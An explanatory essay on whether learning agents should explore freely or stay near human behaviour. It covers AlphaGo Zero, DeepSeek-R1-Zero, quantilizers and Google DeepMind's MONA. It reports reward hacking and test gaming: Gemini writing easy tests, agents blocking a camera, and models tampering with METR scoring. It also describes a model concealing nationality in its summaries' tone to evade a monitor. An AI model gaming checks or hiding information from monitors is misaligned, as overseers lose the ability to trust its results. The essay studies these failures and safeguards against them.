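The first term improves the prediction of the winner, and the last keeps the network's parameters θ small. The middle term is the formula for imitation learning, used here to train the network to imitate the program's own search. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%. If B does better in the simulations, the search might visit A 400 times and B 1,200 times. Training then pushes the network towards 25% for A and 75% for B. The next search starts from the improved network and can look further along good lines.

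Self-play avoids the problem that made random exploration hopeless in the ten-step task. When two random players play Go, one of them wins, so even the first games contain successes to learn from. The opponent also improves at the same rate as the agent, so later games are neither too hard nor too easy.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100–0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days and compared it with earlier programs.

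| Program | Human games in training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (beat leading professionals 60–0 online) | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

The 100–0 score overstates the harm done by human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and a better training algorithm. AlphaGo Master is a more useful comparison because it used essentially the same algorithm and type of network as Zero, but with human data and hand-designed descriptions of the board. Master was rated 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee, and Zero only 327 points above Master. With a gap of 327 points, the stronger program would be expected to win about 87% of games, and Zero won their match 89–11. The comparison does not separate the effect of the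 human games from that of the hand-designed descriptions.

Master was also far stronger than any person, even though its training used human data. AlphaGo could also depart from its human examples. In its second game against Lee Sedol, it played move 37, which it estimated a human player would choose about once in 10,000 times. Human examples may have made these programs weaker than they could have been, but the programs still became stronger than the people who supplied the games.

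DeepMind trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's only to predict human moves, and it played much worse than Zero. It remained better than Zero at predicting professionals' moves, but Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. An agent that matches experts more often is therefore not necessarily a stronger player.

Zero's openings changed during training in a way that imitation would have discouraged. Professional players learn standard corner sequences called *joseki*, and Zero rediscovered several of them. After 10 hours it most often played a weak corner move. After 47 hours its most frequent sequence was the "3-3 invasion", which professionals also play often, but it later played a new variation more often. Zero also learned about ladders, chases that can run across the whole board, only late in training, although human beginners learn about them early.

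### A language model that learned from answers alone

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tested a similar idea on language models. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues hypothesise that the human-defined reasoning patterns a model learns in supervised fine-tuning limit its exploration. They skipped supervised fine-tuning and created DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model.

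The researchers gave the model problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics questions and programming tasks. They told it to write its reasoning before its answer, but not how to reason. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for following this format. The researchers did not use a learned reward model for these tasks because of the risk of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

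Training used GRPO with groups of G = 16 answers to each problem. The answers earned rewards r₁ to r₁₆, and each received an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training then adjusted the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

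where ρᵢ is the answer's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. The clipping removes any benefit from changing that ratio too far in one update.

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct, and each correct answer earns 1 and each wrong one 0. The correct answers then have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage rises to 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect on the policy. All correct answers in the group get the same advantage, whether or not their reasoning resembles a textbook's.

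The KL penalty was also weak, with a weight β of 0.001, and the researchers replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The model could therefore move far from its starting point over 10,400 steps, provided it did so gradually.

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of many answers to each problem. The model's reasoning also became much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. The reward did not depend on length or checking, so training must have reinforced these behaviors because they led to correct answers more often. Silver and Sutton cite DeepSeek's results as evidence that self-generated data can replace expert examples in ordinary written mathematics.

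DeepSeek-R1-Zero was hard to use, however. People struggled to read its reasoning, which often mixed English and Chinese, and its training had concentrated on problems with checkable answers. For DeepSeek-R1, the researchers therefore brought back human-aligned examples, fine-tuning the base model on thousands of solutions in a more natural, conversational style. Many of these began as R1-Zero's own solutions, which people and another language model made more readable. The examples therefore taught the model how to present solutions at least as much as how to solve problems.

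DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning with an extra reward for the share of words in the intended language. This reward slightly reduced performance. Next, DeepSeek fine-tuned on about 800,000 more examples and ran a last round of reinforcement learning, which also used reward models of human preferences.

| Test | R1-Zero | Human-aligned examples only | The same, after reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
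|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Graduate-level science, GPQA Diamond (%) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces programming rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 2,029 |
| Following instructions, IF-Eval (%) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

The table gives the hypothesis only mixed support. The low AIME score after the human-aligned examples comes from a model that had not had reinforcement learning, so it is weak evidence about exploration. After reinforcement learning, that model still scored lower than R1-Zero in mathematics and science, but higher in programming and in following instructions. The AIME gap was 3.9 points, or about one problem in 30. The final model scored higher than R1-Zero on AIME but not on the science questions.

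These models also differ in their rewards and training data, so the gaps may have causes other than the human examples. A direct test would train two copies of one base model with the same rewards and problems, but first train one of them to imitate human reasoning. R1-Zero does show that a pretrained model can make very large gains in mathematics without first imitating human reasoning.

### Hand-designed strategies in programming contests

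People can also direct a model after training by designing a procedure for it to follow when solving a problem. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares such a procedure with what a later model learned to do by itself.

OpenAI prepared a specialised model, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for secondary-school students. Its engineers split each problem into subtasks and had the model write 10,000 programs for each subtask. They grouped programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs, scored the groups, and used the scores to choose up to 50 programs to submit per problem. Under contest rules, the system scored 213 points and ranked around the middle of the human competitors. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold.

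The later model, o3, was trained with more reinforcement learning and used no such procedure. It scored 396 with the usual 50 submissions. On Codeforces, a website for programming contests, the hand-designed procedure had raised o1-ioi's rating from 1,807 to 2,214, while o3 reached 2,724 without it. Human design brought a quick gain, and a more general method with more computation soon exceeded it, which resembles the pattern described in *The Bitter Lesson*.

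OpenAI's researchers noticed that o3 had developed a way of checking its work. On some difficult problems, it wrote a slow but simple program that tried every possibility, then compared the program's outputs with those of its faster solution. Human contestants use the same technique, so o3 learned a known strategy without a procedure that required it, rather than finding a new one.

The comparison between o1-ioi and o3 changed both the model and the strategy, so it can't show how much o3 gained from the freedom to develop its own. People also still designed the rule for choosing which solutions to submit, though it was much simpler than the one for o1-ioi. OpenAI generated about 1,000 solutions per problem with o3 and submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most computation.

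### Thirty hours on an island

R1-Zero and o3 both practised tasks that people had set. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) removed the tasks as well. It placed 13 copies of an agent called Eko on a simulated island with hills, twelve blocks, a rock and a ring. Eko, a coding assistant running on the language model Claude Opus 4.7, controlled a body through text commands. The agents received no goal or reward. For 30 hours they climbed, built towers, drew patterns with the blocks and tested the island's physics.

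Every hour, the researchers reset the island and cleared the agent's working context, but kept the notes it had written to files. They did not train the model's weights, so the agent could learn only through these notes. Most researchers would not call this reinforcement learning, but the experiment still bears on what an agent can find without instructions.

Afterwards, the experienced agents and 13 fresh copies each had one hour for each of four goals. When the goal was to put as many objects as possible on the Spire, the island's highest point, the experienced agents averaged 10.3 and the fresh ones 3.5. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two towers five blocks high when asked to build towers of that height, compared with two of the 13 fresh agents. Only three experienced agents failed to throw a block onto the Spire from the ground, compared with more than half of the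 fresh agents. The experienced agents were no better at building the tallest tower.

Cloos and colleagues tested whether the notes caused these gains by deleting particular discoveries from them. The island starts with enough blocks for two towers, but throwing the rock hard enough produces more blocks. When they erased every mention of this trick from one agent's notes, the agent's average fell from six towers to two, while its results on the other goals did not change.

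Six agents discovered that a block thrown mid-jump keeps the jump's upward speed and flies much higher than one thrown from the ground. The island's designers did not know that their simulator allowed this, so they could not have included it in demonstrations or instructions. After the researchers erased the technique from one agent's notes, the time that agent needed to land a block on the Spire rose from one minute to 19.

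The agents' notes could also limit them. One agent wrote that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. This was false, and its towers grew taller once the researchers deleted the note. Another never recorded how to jump onto a platform, and never reached one in 30 hours. An agent without a teacher can therefore limit its exploration by following a bad rule of its own, much as it could by following a mistaken teacher.

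The fresh agents had no experience of the island, so the experiment doesn't show that free exploration beats 30 hours of practice on assigned tasks, or a short manual written by someone who knows the island. The agents also brought much from human culture. They played basketball and bowling, laid out constellations and wrote their names. Their instructions in the main experiment described them as curious and easily bored.

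### The human input that remained

Critics point out that the main successes of learning without human examples still depended on people. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but people gave it the exact rules of Go. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* episode, Jang, a robotics researcher who has rebuilt AlphaGo, explains that even these rules had to be adapted. Human players end a game by agreeing on who controls which territory, but Go programs use a version of the rules that lets a computer decide this without agreement. Few tasks outside games and formal mathematics have such a clear definition of success.

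Exact rules also make a fast simulator possible, and AlphaGo Zero relied on one both to practise and to search for its moves. Without search, its rating fell by 2,130 points, to slightly below that of the first AlphaGo. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, AlphaGo's search suggests a better action at every move, while a language model must learn from final results alone which of its tokens mattered.

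Sutton's argument about falling costs applies to the simulator. According to Jang, the open-source project KataGo cut the computation needed to train a very strong Go program from scratch by a factor of 40 in 2020, and work that once took a DeepMind team can now be done with a few thousand dollars of rented computing. Cheaper computation makes practice less expensive, but it doesn't provide rules for tasks that lack them.

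R1-Zero depended on people in a different way. Its base model had learned from a huge amount of human text, including worked solutions to mathematics problems, and people had also supplied the problems and correct answers. The 15.6% starting score matters because GRPO needs some successes to reinforce. If the model had that chance on every problem, a group of 16 attempts would contain at least one success 93% of the time. A network with random parameters would almost never write a readable answer, let alone a correct one.

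*Agent Learning via Early Experience*, which studies other language-model agents, also stresses "the necessity of a strong initialization" before reinforcement learning. The paper proposes an intermediate stage in which agents learn from their own interactions without rewards, so this experience supplements human examples instead of replacing them. This stage produced better policies than imitation alone, and better final results when reinforcement learning followed.

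AlphaGo Zero shows that an agent can reach superhuman strength at Go without human examples when it has exact rules and a simulator that takes little compute. R1-Zero supports the narrower claim that a model already trained on human text may not need demonstrations of how to reason. There is a separate dispute about whether its training created new abilities or made existing ones more reliable.

Silver and Sutton accept much of this. They write that earlier agents trained in simulators never progressed to open-ended problems, and that human data gave language models their breadth. They also concede that agents which move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. Under their proposal, people would still help set the reward. A user might ask an agent to "improve my fitness", and a network would turn that request into a score based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The network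 would then adjust how it combines these measurements according to how satisfied the user later was. They argue that this way "a small amount of human data may facilitate a large amount of autonomous ...".

The agent could find methods that no trainer had thought of, and the user would judge the results. This works best when people can judge the outcome, such as whether they are fitter. If they cannot judge the outcome well either, the problem that Silver and Sutton see in human ratings returns, because the user's satisfaction would adjust the reward in the wrong direction.

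## The case for staying close to human behaviour

Silver and Sutton want agents to find methods that no trainer has thought of, but an agent that searches freely keeps whatever earns reward, including strategies that nobody wanted. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes an agent that learned to play video pinball by trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce and score indefinitely, instead of hitting it around the table. Eko's mid-jump throw on the island was a similar discovery. Whether such a trick is ingenuity or reward hacking depends on what the designer wanted, which the reward does not specify.

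More exploration makes an agent more likely to find both good strategies and strategies that fool the scorer. Suppose one strategy in a million fools the scorer. An agent that tries a thousand strategies has a 0.1% chance of finding one that does, while an agent that tries ten million almost certainly will. Training then makes the agent use that strategy more often. Under GRPO, a rare success has a large effect on the policy, whether or not the success is genuine. People who want agents to stay close to human behaviour accept losing some good strategies when the reward has errors and a bad strategy could do serious damage.

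### An agent that copies its user

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, describes the simplest agent that stays close to human behaviour in Arbital's *Against mimicry*, a post from his blog on AI control. His "copycat" predicts what its user would do in its situation and does the same. It will not plot to take over the world unless the user would. Nobody has to list the possible disasters in advance, because the copycat avoids anything the user would avoid.

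Christiano thinks that some obvious objections to imitation are less serious than they look. A person is never in a robot's situation, but can operate the robot by remote control, and the agent can copy those commands. If the person is bad at the task, a second AI system can help with the demonstrations, for example by handling basic motions while the person decides how to combine them.

He thinks a deeper problem is that a machine can rarely copy a person exactly. Suppose a person stacks blocks in three seconds but knocks the pile over in 5% of attempts. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock the pile over just as the person does. By many natural measures, the robot's best imitation is to fail every time. With the person's behaviour as the reference, a robot that always fails has a KL divergence of 3.0, the natural logarithm of 20. A robot that even occasionally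 stacks the blocks slowly has an infinite divergence, because the person never does that. Yet the person wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, so a useful robot has to do something its user would not do.

In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano suggests that the person should act in a way the machine can copy. He imagines a game with three players. Hugh is the person, Arthur is the AI system in training, and Eva is another AI system that looks at their work and guesses who did it. Hugh and Arthur each try to make Eva think he is the other, but Hugh must always complete the task. With the blocks, a three-second stack would give Hugh away, so he would slow down to ten seconds, and Arthur could then copy a success instead of a failure.

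Nobody rewards Arthur for what its actions achieve in the world. Hugh alone decides how to achieve the result, which in Christiano's view makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. However, Arthur can learn only what both of them can do in the same way. For example, if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur doesn't learn to move. The game also works only if Eva can tell success from failure and Hugh can understand what distinguishes his behaviour from Arthur's. Christiano expects harder tasks to need further stages in which AI assistants extend what Hugh can do, and he is unsure how often this would work.

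### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a way for an agent to improve on its human examples by a limited amount. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, explains her design, the *quantilizer*. It chooses an action in four steps:

1. Start from a distribution D(a), which gives the probability that a person would take each action a.
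2. Rank the actions by the score the designer has written.
3. Keep the highest-scoring actions that together make up a fraction q of the probability.
4. Choose one of these at random, in proportion to how likely a person would be to take it.

With q = 0.1, a quantilizer could draw 1,000 plans from a model of human behaviour, sort them by score and pick one at random from the best 100. With q = 1, it imitates people. As q approaches 0, it approaches an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action a person might take.

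Taylor (2016) gives an example of the danger. People ask an AI system to cure Parkinson's disease, and it plans to spread robotic laboratories that run fast, efficient experiments but badly damage the biosphere. The plan might score highest if the score measures only progress towards a cure. A quantilizer would be unlikely to choose it, because hardly any human researcher would.

The bound on harm follows from how the quantilizer samples. Since the kept actions make up a fraction q of the probability, the quantilizer divides each one's probability by q so that the total is 1. It never takes the other actions. Its probability Q(a) of taking any action is therefore at most D(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm that an action does and the score leaves out, and this harm is never negative, then

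$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[c]$$

A quantilizer chooses at random from the top-scoring fraction q of human actions, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of human behaviour. Suppose one human action in 10,000 is disastrous. On average, the quantilizer then causes a disaster at most once in 1,000 choices with q = 0.1, and at most once in 100 with q = 0.01. It reaches these rates only if every disastrous action scores among the best. The bound holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are disastrous.

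The bound also limits good actions. If no person would ever take an action, D(a) is zero and the quantilizer never takes it, however high its score. By AlphaGo's estimate, move 37 was as rare among human players as the disaster in the example. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would play it at most once in 100 times. Playing it every time would require a q of 1/10,000 or less, which would also allow the disaster every time. The bound depends only on how rare an action is among people, so any q that allows a rare brilliant action also allows an equally rare terrible one.

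The bound also assumes that the score never undervalues an action by much. Carey shows that a quantilizer has the best guaranteed performance when the score may greatly overvalue actions but not greatly undervalue them. In the opposite case, either plain imitation or plain maximisation has a better guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers, which imitated only the highest-scoring human demonstrations, on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. A car between two hills earned reward for moving to the right, although the aim was to reach the finish quickly. A one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the aim was to stay up and move forward. In video pinball, Carey added a hidden penalty for trapping the ball. Agents trained to maximise the reward exploited it in all three tasks; the robot, for instance, leaned forward until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the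 reward-maximising agents every time.

Quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only with the one-legged robot. They did somewhat worse in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee. Lack of data may be one reason, since the best tenth of Carey's 380 pinball recordings is only 38 games. The tests support quantilizers more as protection against a bad reward than as a way to outperform people.

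Quantilizers have another weakness when they make many choices in a row, and MIRI reports that they behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster takes five particular steps, and a person takes each of them one time in ten. A person would complete the sequence once in 100,000 attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that chooses each step separately could complete it every time, provided each step scores in the best tenth. If it chose among whole plans instead, it would complete the sequence at most once in 10,000 attempts. But the designer would then need to estimate how likely people are to carry out each whole plan, which is much harder than estimating how likely they are to take the next step.

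### When the model of human behaviour is wrong

In practice, developers usually have only a model that predicts what people would do. They typically keep a language model close to it with a KL penalty, which limits the average departure but, unlike a quantilizer, sets no cap for each action. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that this may not keep the agent close to human behaviour.

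Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of one in 1,000 because it has too little data to rule the action out. This is a tiny error by the standards of imitation learning. An agent that then takes the action every time gets a KL penalty of only 6.9, even though its KL divergence from real people's behaviour is infinite. A quantilizer built on the same imitator with q = 0.01 could take the action up to 10% of the time.

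Cohen and colleagues prove that such errors persist in new situations, even for an ideal imitator with a great deal of data. For any theory of how people act that fits the data so far, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new event happens, and from then on predicts that people will do whatever earns the most reward. The data fit both theories equally well because the event has never happened. An ideal imitator gives simpler theories more weight, halving a theory's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it. If describing the switch took 20 extra bits, the second theory would have about a millionth of the first one's weight. An agent could then behave as the second theory predicts for any length of time with a total penalty of about 14. More data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened keep turning up.

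This ideal imitator is impossible to build, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with a real language model, Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the model the agent had to stay close to. The agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral was limited to 10 or 20 for each conversation of 256 tokens.

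The agents, acting as teachers, learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and the student was more likely to stay silent when the teacher did. Starting this pattern used up much of the budget, but continuing it used almost none. A budget of 10 corresponds to behaviour that the reference model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would answer a student like this. Another language model compared transcripts and judged untrained Mixtral's teaching better than that of the agents with a budget of 20 in 89% of cases.

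The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence was a simple behaviour that the agent could exploit, but the proof requires a behaviour that is simple because it earns high reward, and silence was simple for other reasons. The study included only six agents, after the researchers discarded a seventh that had learned too little. The objection applies mainly to agents that seek reward while staying near an imitator. Mixtral on its own would rarely produce long silences, so the result is much weaker evidence against plain imitation.

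Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator that considers every plausible theory of how people act and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If three theories give an action 5%, 2% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. Whenever the theories disagree, the probabilities add up to less than one, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, an agent close to this imitator is at least as close to real people. Nobody has found a practical way to build it, and Cohen and colleagues accept that any such constraint could hold back a superhuman agent.

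### Human foresight in place of later reward

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind proposed tying an agent to what people can foresee instead of what they would do. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which two or more steps together earn a high reward that no single step would earn alone. For example, an agent might first disable a check and then do what the check would have caught. People may miss this because neither step looks alarming by itself.

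An ordinary agent learns such plans because later reward makes earlier steps more attractive. At each step, it maximises its immediate reward plus the reward it expects to follow. A MONA agent maximises the immediate reward plus an approval score, r^A:

$$\text{ordinary: } \max_a \Big( r(s_t,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 1} \gamma^k r_{t+k}\Big] \Big) \qquad\quad \text{MONA: } \max_a \big( r(s_t,a) + r^{A}(s_t,a) \big)$$

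An overseer sets the approval score by judging how useful the step will be later, without seeing what actually happens. The overseer can be a person, a program or another model.

With Leonardo's toy box, pressing the red box is useful only because the lid can open a step later. A MONA agent does not learn from that later reward, so it learns to press only if the overseer approves of pressing. If the overseer thinks pressing is pointless, the agent never learns to open a red box.

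The MONA agent can still gain by making a single step look better than it is, for example by flattering a user who is rating its answer. But it gains nothing from preparing a trick that earns reward later, because the later reward does not affect how it learns the earlier step. MONA is also less restrictive than imitation, because the overseer can approve steps they would not have taken themselves.

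### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments designed to encourage a multi-step hack. Both kinds of agent received the same rewards and approval scores, but only the ordinary agents could learn to take an early step because of a reward that came later.

In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another language model checked that each test was correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. One problem was to determine whether a triangle was isosceles. If every test used an isosceles triangle, a program that always answered "true" would pass them all. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write easy tests of this kind. It earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of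 thorough tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs. Both models tried the hack during training, but MONA removed the incentive to repeat it.

In the second environment, Gemini rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to approve the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

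The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning hid the nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the finances of a Welsh applicant, whom the data favoured, positively, but warned that an English applicant with identical finances had very little income left after expenses. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the model's accuracy fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed the same. The MONA model scored about as well as a model could without using nationality.

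The monitor may have contributed little to the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still hid the information. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model to pass hidden information to itself, but it is weak evidence that monitoring causes this.

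The third environment, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned a point for pushing a box into the hole, and the game ended once the camera detected this. The agent could score with both boxes if it first used one to block the camera. Agents that learned from rewards many steps ahead did this, but MONA agents did not. When the researchers added errors to the approval score, the MONA agents completed the task less reliably. Letting the agents look a few steps further ahead restored good performance, and even with large errors, agents in some settings did not block the camera.

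All three environments were simple, and the researchers had designed each around a known hack. The results show that the method works as intended on such hacks, but not how much useful behaviour an agent would lose on a long, realistic task, where an overseer would have to foresee the value of thousands of steps.

### The source of the approval

MONA works only if the overseer does not base approval on results. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of the loan task in which the overseer's approval of a summary depended on what a separate, fixed model decided after reading it. The hack returned, because the trained model soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the fixed model to the profitable decision.

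This finding conflicts with Silver and Sutton's proposal. They want rewards that measure consequences, because people misjudge ideas before seeing the results and may reject good ones. Farquhar and colleagues are more worried about rewarding bad ideas, since an agent can learn to produce results that merely look good, so they want approval that ignores consequences.

A follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), replaced the exact approval score with a learned one. One classifier predicted whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour, another predicted whether it belonged to the hack, and the score was the difference between their predictions. Heath compared the best result with data that the original researchers had released.

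| Camera Dropbox agent | Hacked the reward | Behaved as intended | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% | 88.1% |

The agent with learned approval never hacked the reward, but it usually failed to do anything useful. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and attributes the failures to insufficient training. With so little training, the agent also had little chance to learn the hack, so the experiment does not show whether learned approval would remain safe in a competent agent.

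### Reward hacking in language models

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the models of the time. They recommended better monitoring first, because developers could still detect most reward hacking and correct it before it did serious harm. They expected this to change as models became more capable.

Some language models already exploit the way they are scored. Heath cites an experiment by Denison and colleagues in which language models went from flattering users to subtler forms of tampering with their reward. METR, which tests AI models, reported in 2025 that some models had tampered with the scoring of its tests.

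METR's findings make it harder to dismiss reward hacking as a problem only in toy environments. They do not show how the models came to behave this way, since a model can learn to cheat from human text as well as from its own exploration. They also do not show that MONA would have helped, because some cheating takes only one step. For example, Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA would not prevent a model in the programming environment from writing a program that recognises each test and returns the stored answer.

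### Whether people can judge an unfamiliar strategy

The main objection to all these proposals is that they also exclude good strategies. The standard example is AlphaGo's Move 37, which top players at first took for a blunder and recognised as strong only after the game. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the move would have been difficult, perhaps impossible, for AlphaGo to learn under MONA. If similar discoveries are possible in medicine or engineering, an agent limited by human foresight would miss some of them without people ever knowing.

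AlphaGo's move 37 shows that human foresight is limited, but it comes from a game in which the reward has no errors. A move that makes AlphaGo more likely to win is a good move, whatever experts think of it. In most other tasks, a strange strategy with a high score may be a real discovery or may exploit a mistake in the score, and people may be unable to tell which. Human foresight could help protect against such exploits, but Go needs that protection least.

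The two sides disagree most about whether people can judge a strategy they would not have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues argue that evaluating a plan is easier than producing one, so an overseer can approve many plans they could not have devised. Their argument is more plausible for a mathematical proof than for a game move whose value becomes clear only 50 moves later.

Overseers could get help, but each kind of help has a risk. An agent could explain its plan before the overseer decides. This would make some unfamiliar strategies easier to accept, but it would also reward the agent for persuasive explanations, true or not. An overseer could instead ask a research team or a prediction market, in which traders bet on whether a plan will succeed. In the loan task, however, traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and raise the approval for a hack that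 the overseer still did not understand.

How much harm a mistake could do also matters. If someone tries a strange cake recipe and it fails, little is lost, so there is little reason to require approval beforehand. The robotic laboratories in Taylor's example could do irreversible damage before anyone measured the result, so someone would have to judge the plan in advance, however unfamiliar it was. MONA's experiments did not test how well people judge such plans, because a language model or a calculation supplied the approval in all three environments. It therefore remains unknown how often human overseers would reject a good plan that surprised them, or approve a bad one.

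## When specific advice blocks exploration

Advice given before an agent acts can stop it from ever producing a good plan, whereas an overseer who rejects a plan has at least seen it. Suppose a delivery robot makes the same trip every day. Its teacher knows a five-step route that earns a total reward of 6. A shortcut at the first junction would earn 10, but neither the teacher nor the robot has tried it. The teacher recommends the known route in good faith.

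This advice is *overspecific*. It fixes more of the robot's behaviour than the goal requires and steers the robot away from a better route. The harm depends on how engineers build the advice into the learning process. Some methods delay the discovery of the shortcut by a few trips, while others keep the robot on the known route even after it has tried the shortcut and correctly measured its value.

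### One recommendation, built in five ways

The strictest method removes every action except the advised one. The robot then never takes the shortcut, however long it trains. Every trip earns 6, so the robot can't learn from its rewards that a better route exists. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues warn in *Advice-Based Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that hard constraints of this kind can eliminate the best policy. They want advice to influence only what an agent tries first.

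A milder method biases the robot's choice of action. Suppose the robot follows the advice with probability w and otherwise picks one of the two routes at random. Without advice (w = 0), it first takes the shortcut after two trips on average. With w fixed at 0.9, it needs 20. If w starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 after each trip, it needs about six, so advice that fades delays the discovery by only a few trips.

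That calculation assumes that the robot still chooses at random once the advice has faded, but most agents explore less as they learn. By then the advice no longer influences the robot directly, but following it has given the robot an accurate estimate for the route, while its estimate for the shortcut may still be at an initial value of zero. If the robot takes the action with the higher estimate 96% of the time and a random one 4% of the time, it enters the shortcut on 2% of trips. If the shortcut needs three such unfamiliar turns in a row, the chance falls to one in 125,000.

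Toro Icarte and colleagues avoid this problem with a variant of the R-MAX algorithm that treats any untried action as if it earned the highest possible reward. Advice affects only the order in which the agent tries actions. The researchers prove that in an environment without randomness, the agent eventually finds the best policy, whatever the advice.

In a test of the algorithm, an agent had to fetch a key and reach a door on a grid while avoiding nails. Even an agent told to step on every nail eventually recovered. Agents given helpful advice, either to get the key or to get the key and then go to the door, soon had a reasonable policy but took longer to find the best one than an agent without advice. They had spent their time heading for the key, while the agent without advice learned the nearby squares first.

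Engineers can also put advice into the reward. Suppose the robot earns a bonus of 1 for each of the five advised steps. The route is now worth 6 + 5 = 11, and the shortcut is still worth 10. A robot that tries the shortcut and measures its value perfectly will go back to the route. More exploration cannot correct this, because the shortcut is worse under the reward the robot receives. A bonus below 0.8 per step would leave the shortcut ahead, but a designer who does not know about the shortcut cannot work out that limit.

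Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to design a bonus that never changes which policy is best. In *potential-based shaping*, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. Over a trip of T steps, the additions come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] \;=\; \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

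The potential of each state between the start and the end is added when the robot arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so it cancels. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That amount is the same for every path from the start, so the ranking of the paths does not change.

If γ = 1 and the potentials are 0 at the start, 1, 2, 3 and 4 at the four stops along the route, and 0 at the destination, the robot's five steps earn bonuses of +1, +1, +1, +1 and −4, which add up to zero. The route is still worth 6 and the shortcut 10. But the bonuses draw an inexperienced robot along the route, because it collects the first +1 immediately and reaches the −4 only at the end. The proof concerns which policy is best and does not guarantee that the robot finds it. A robot that settles on the route before trying the shortcut will keep following the route.

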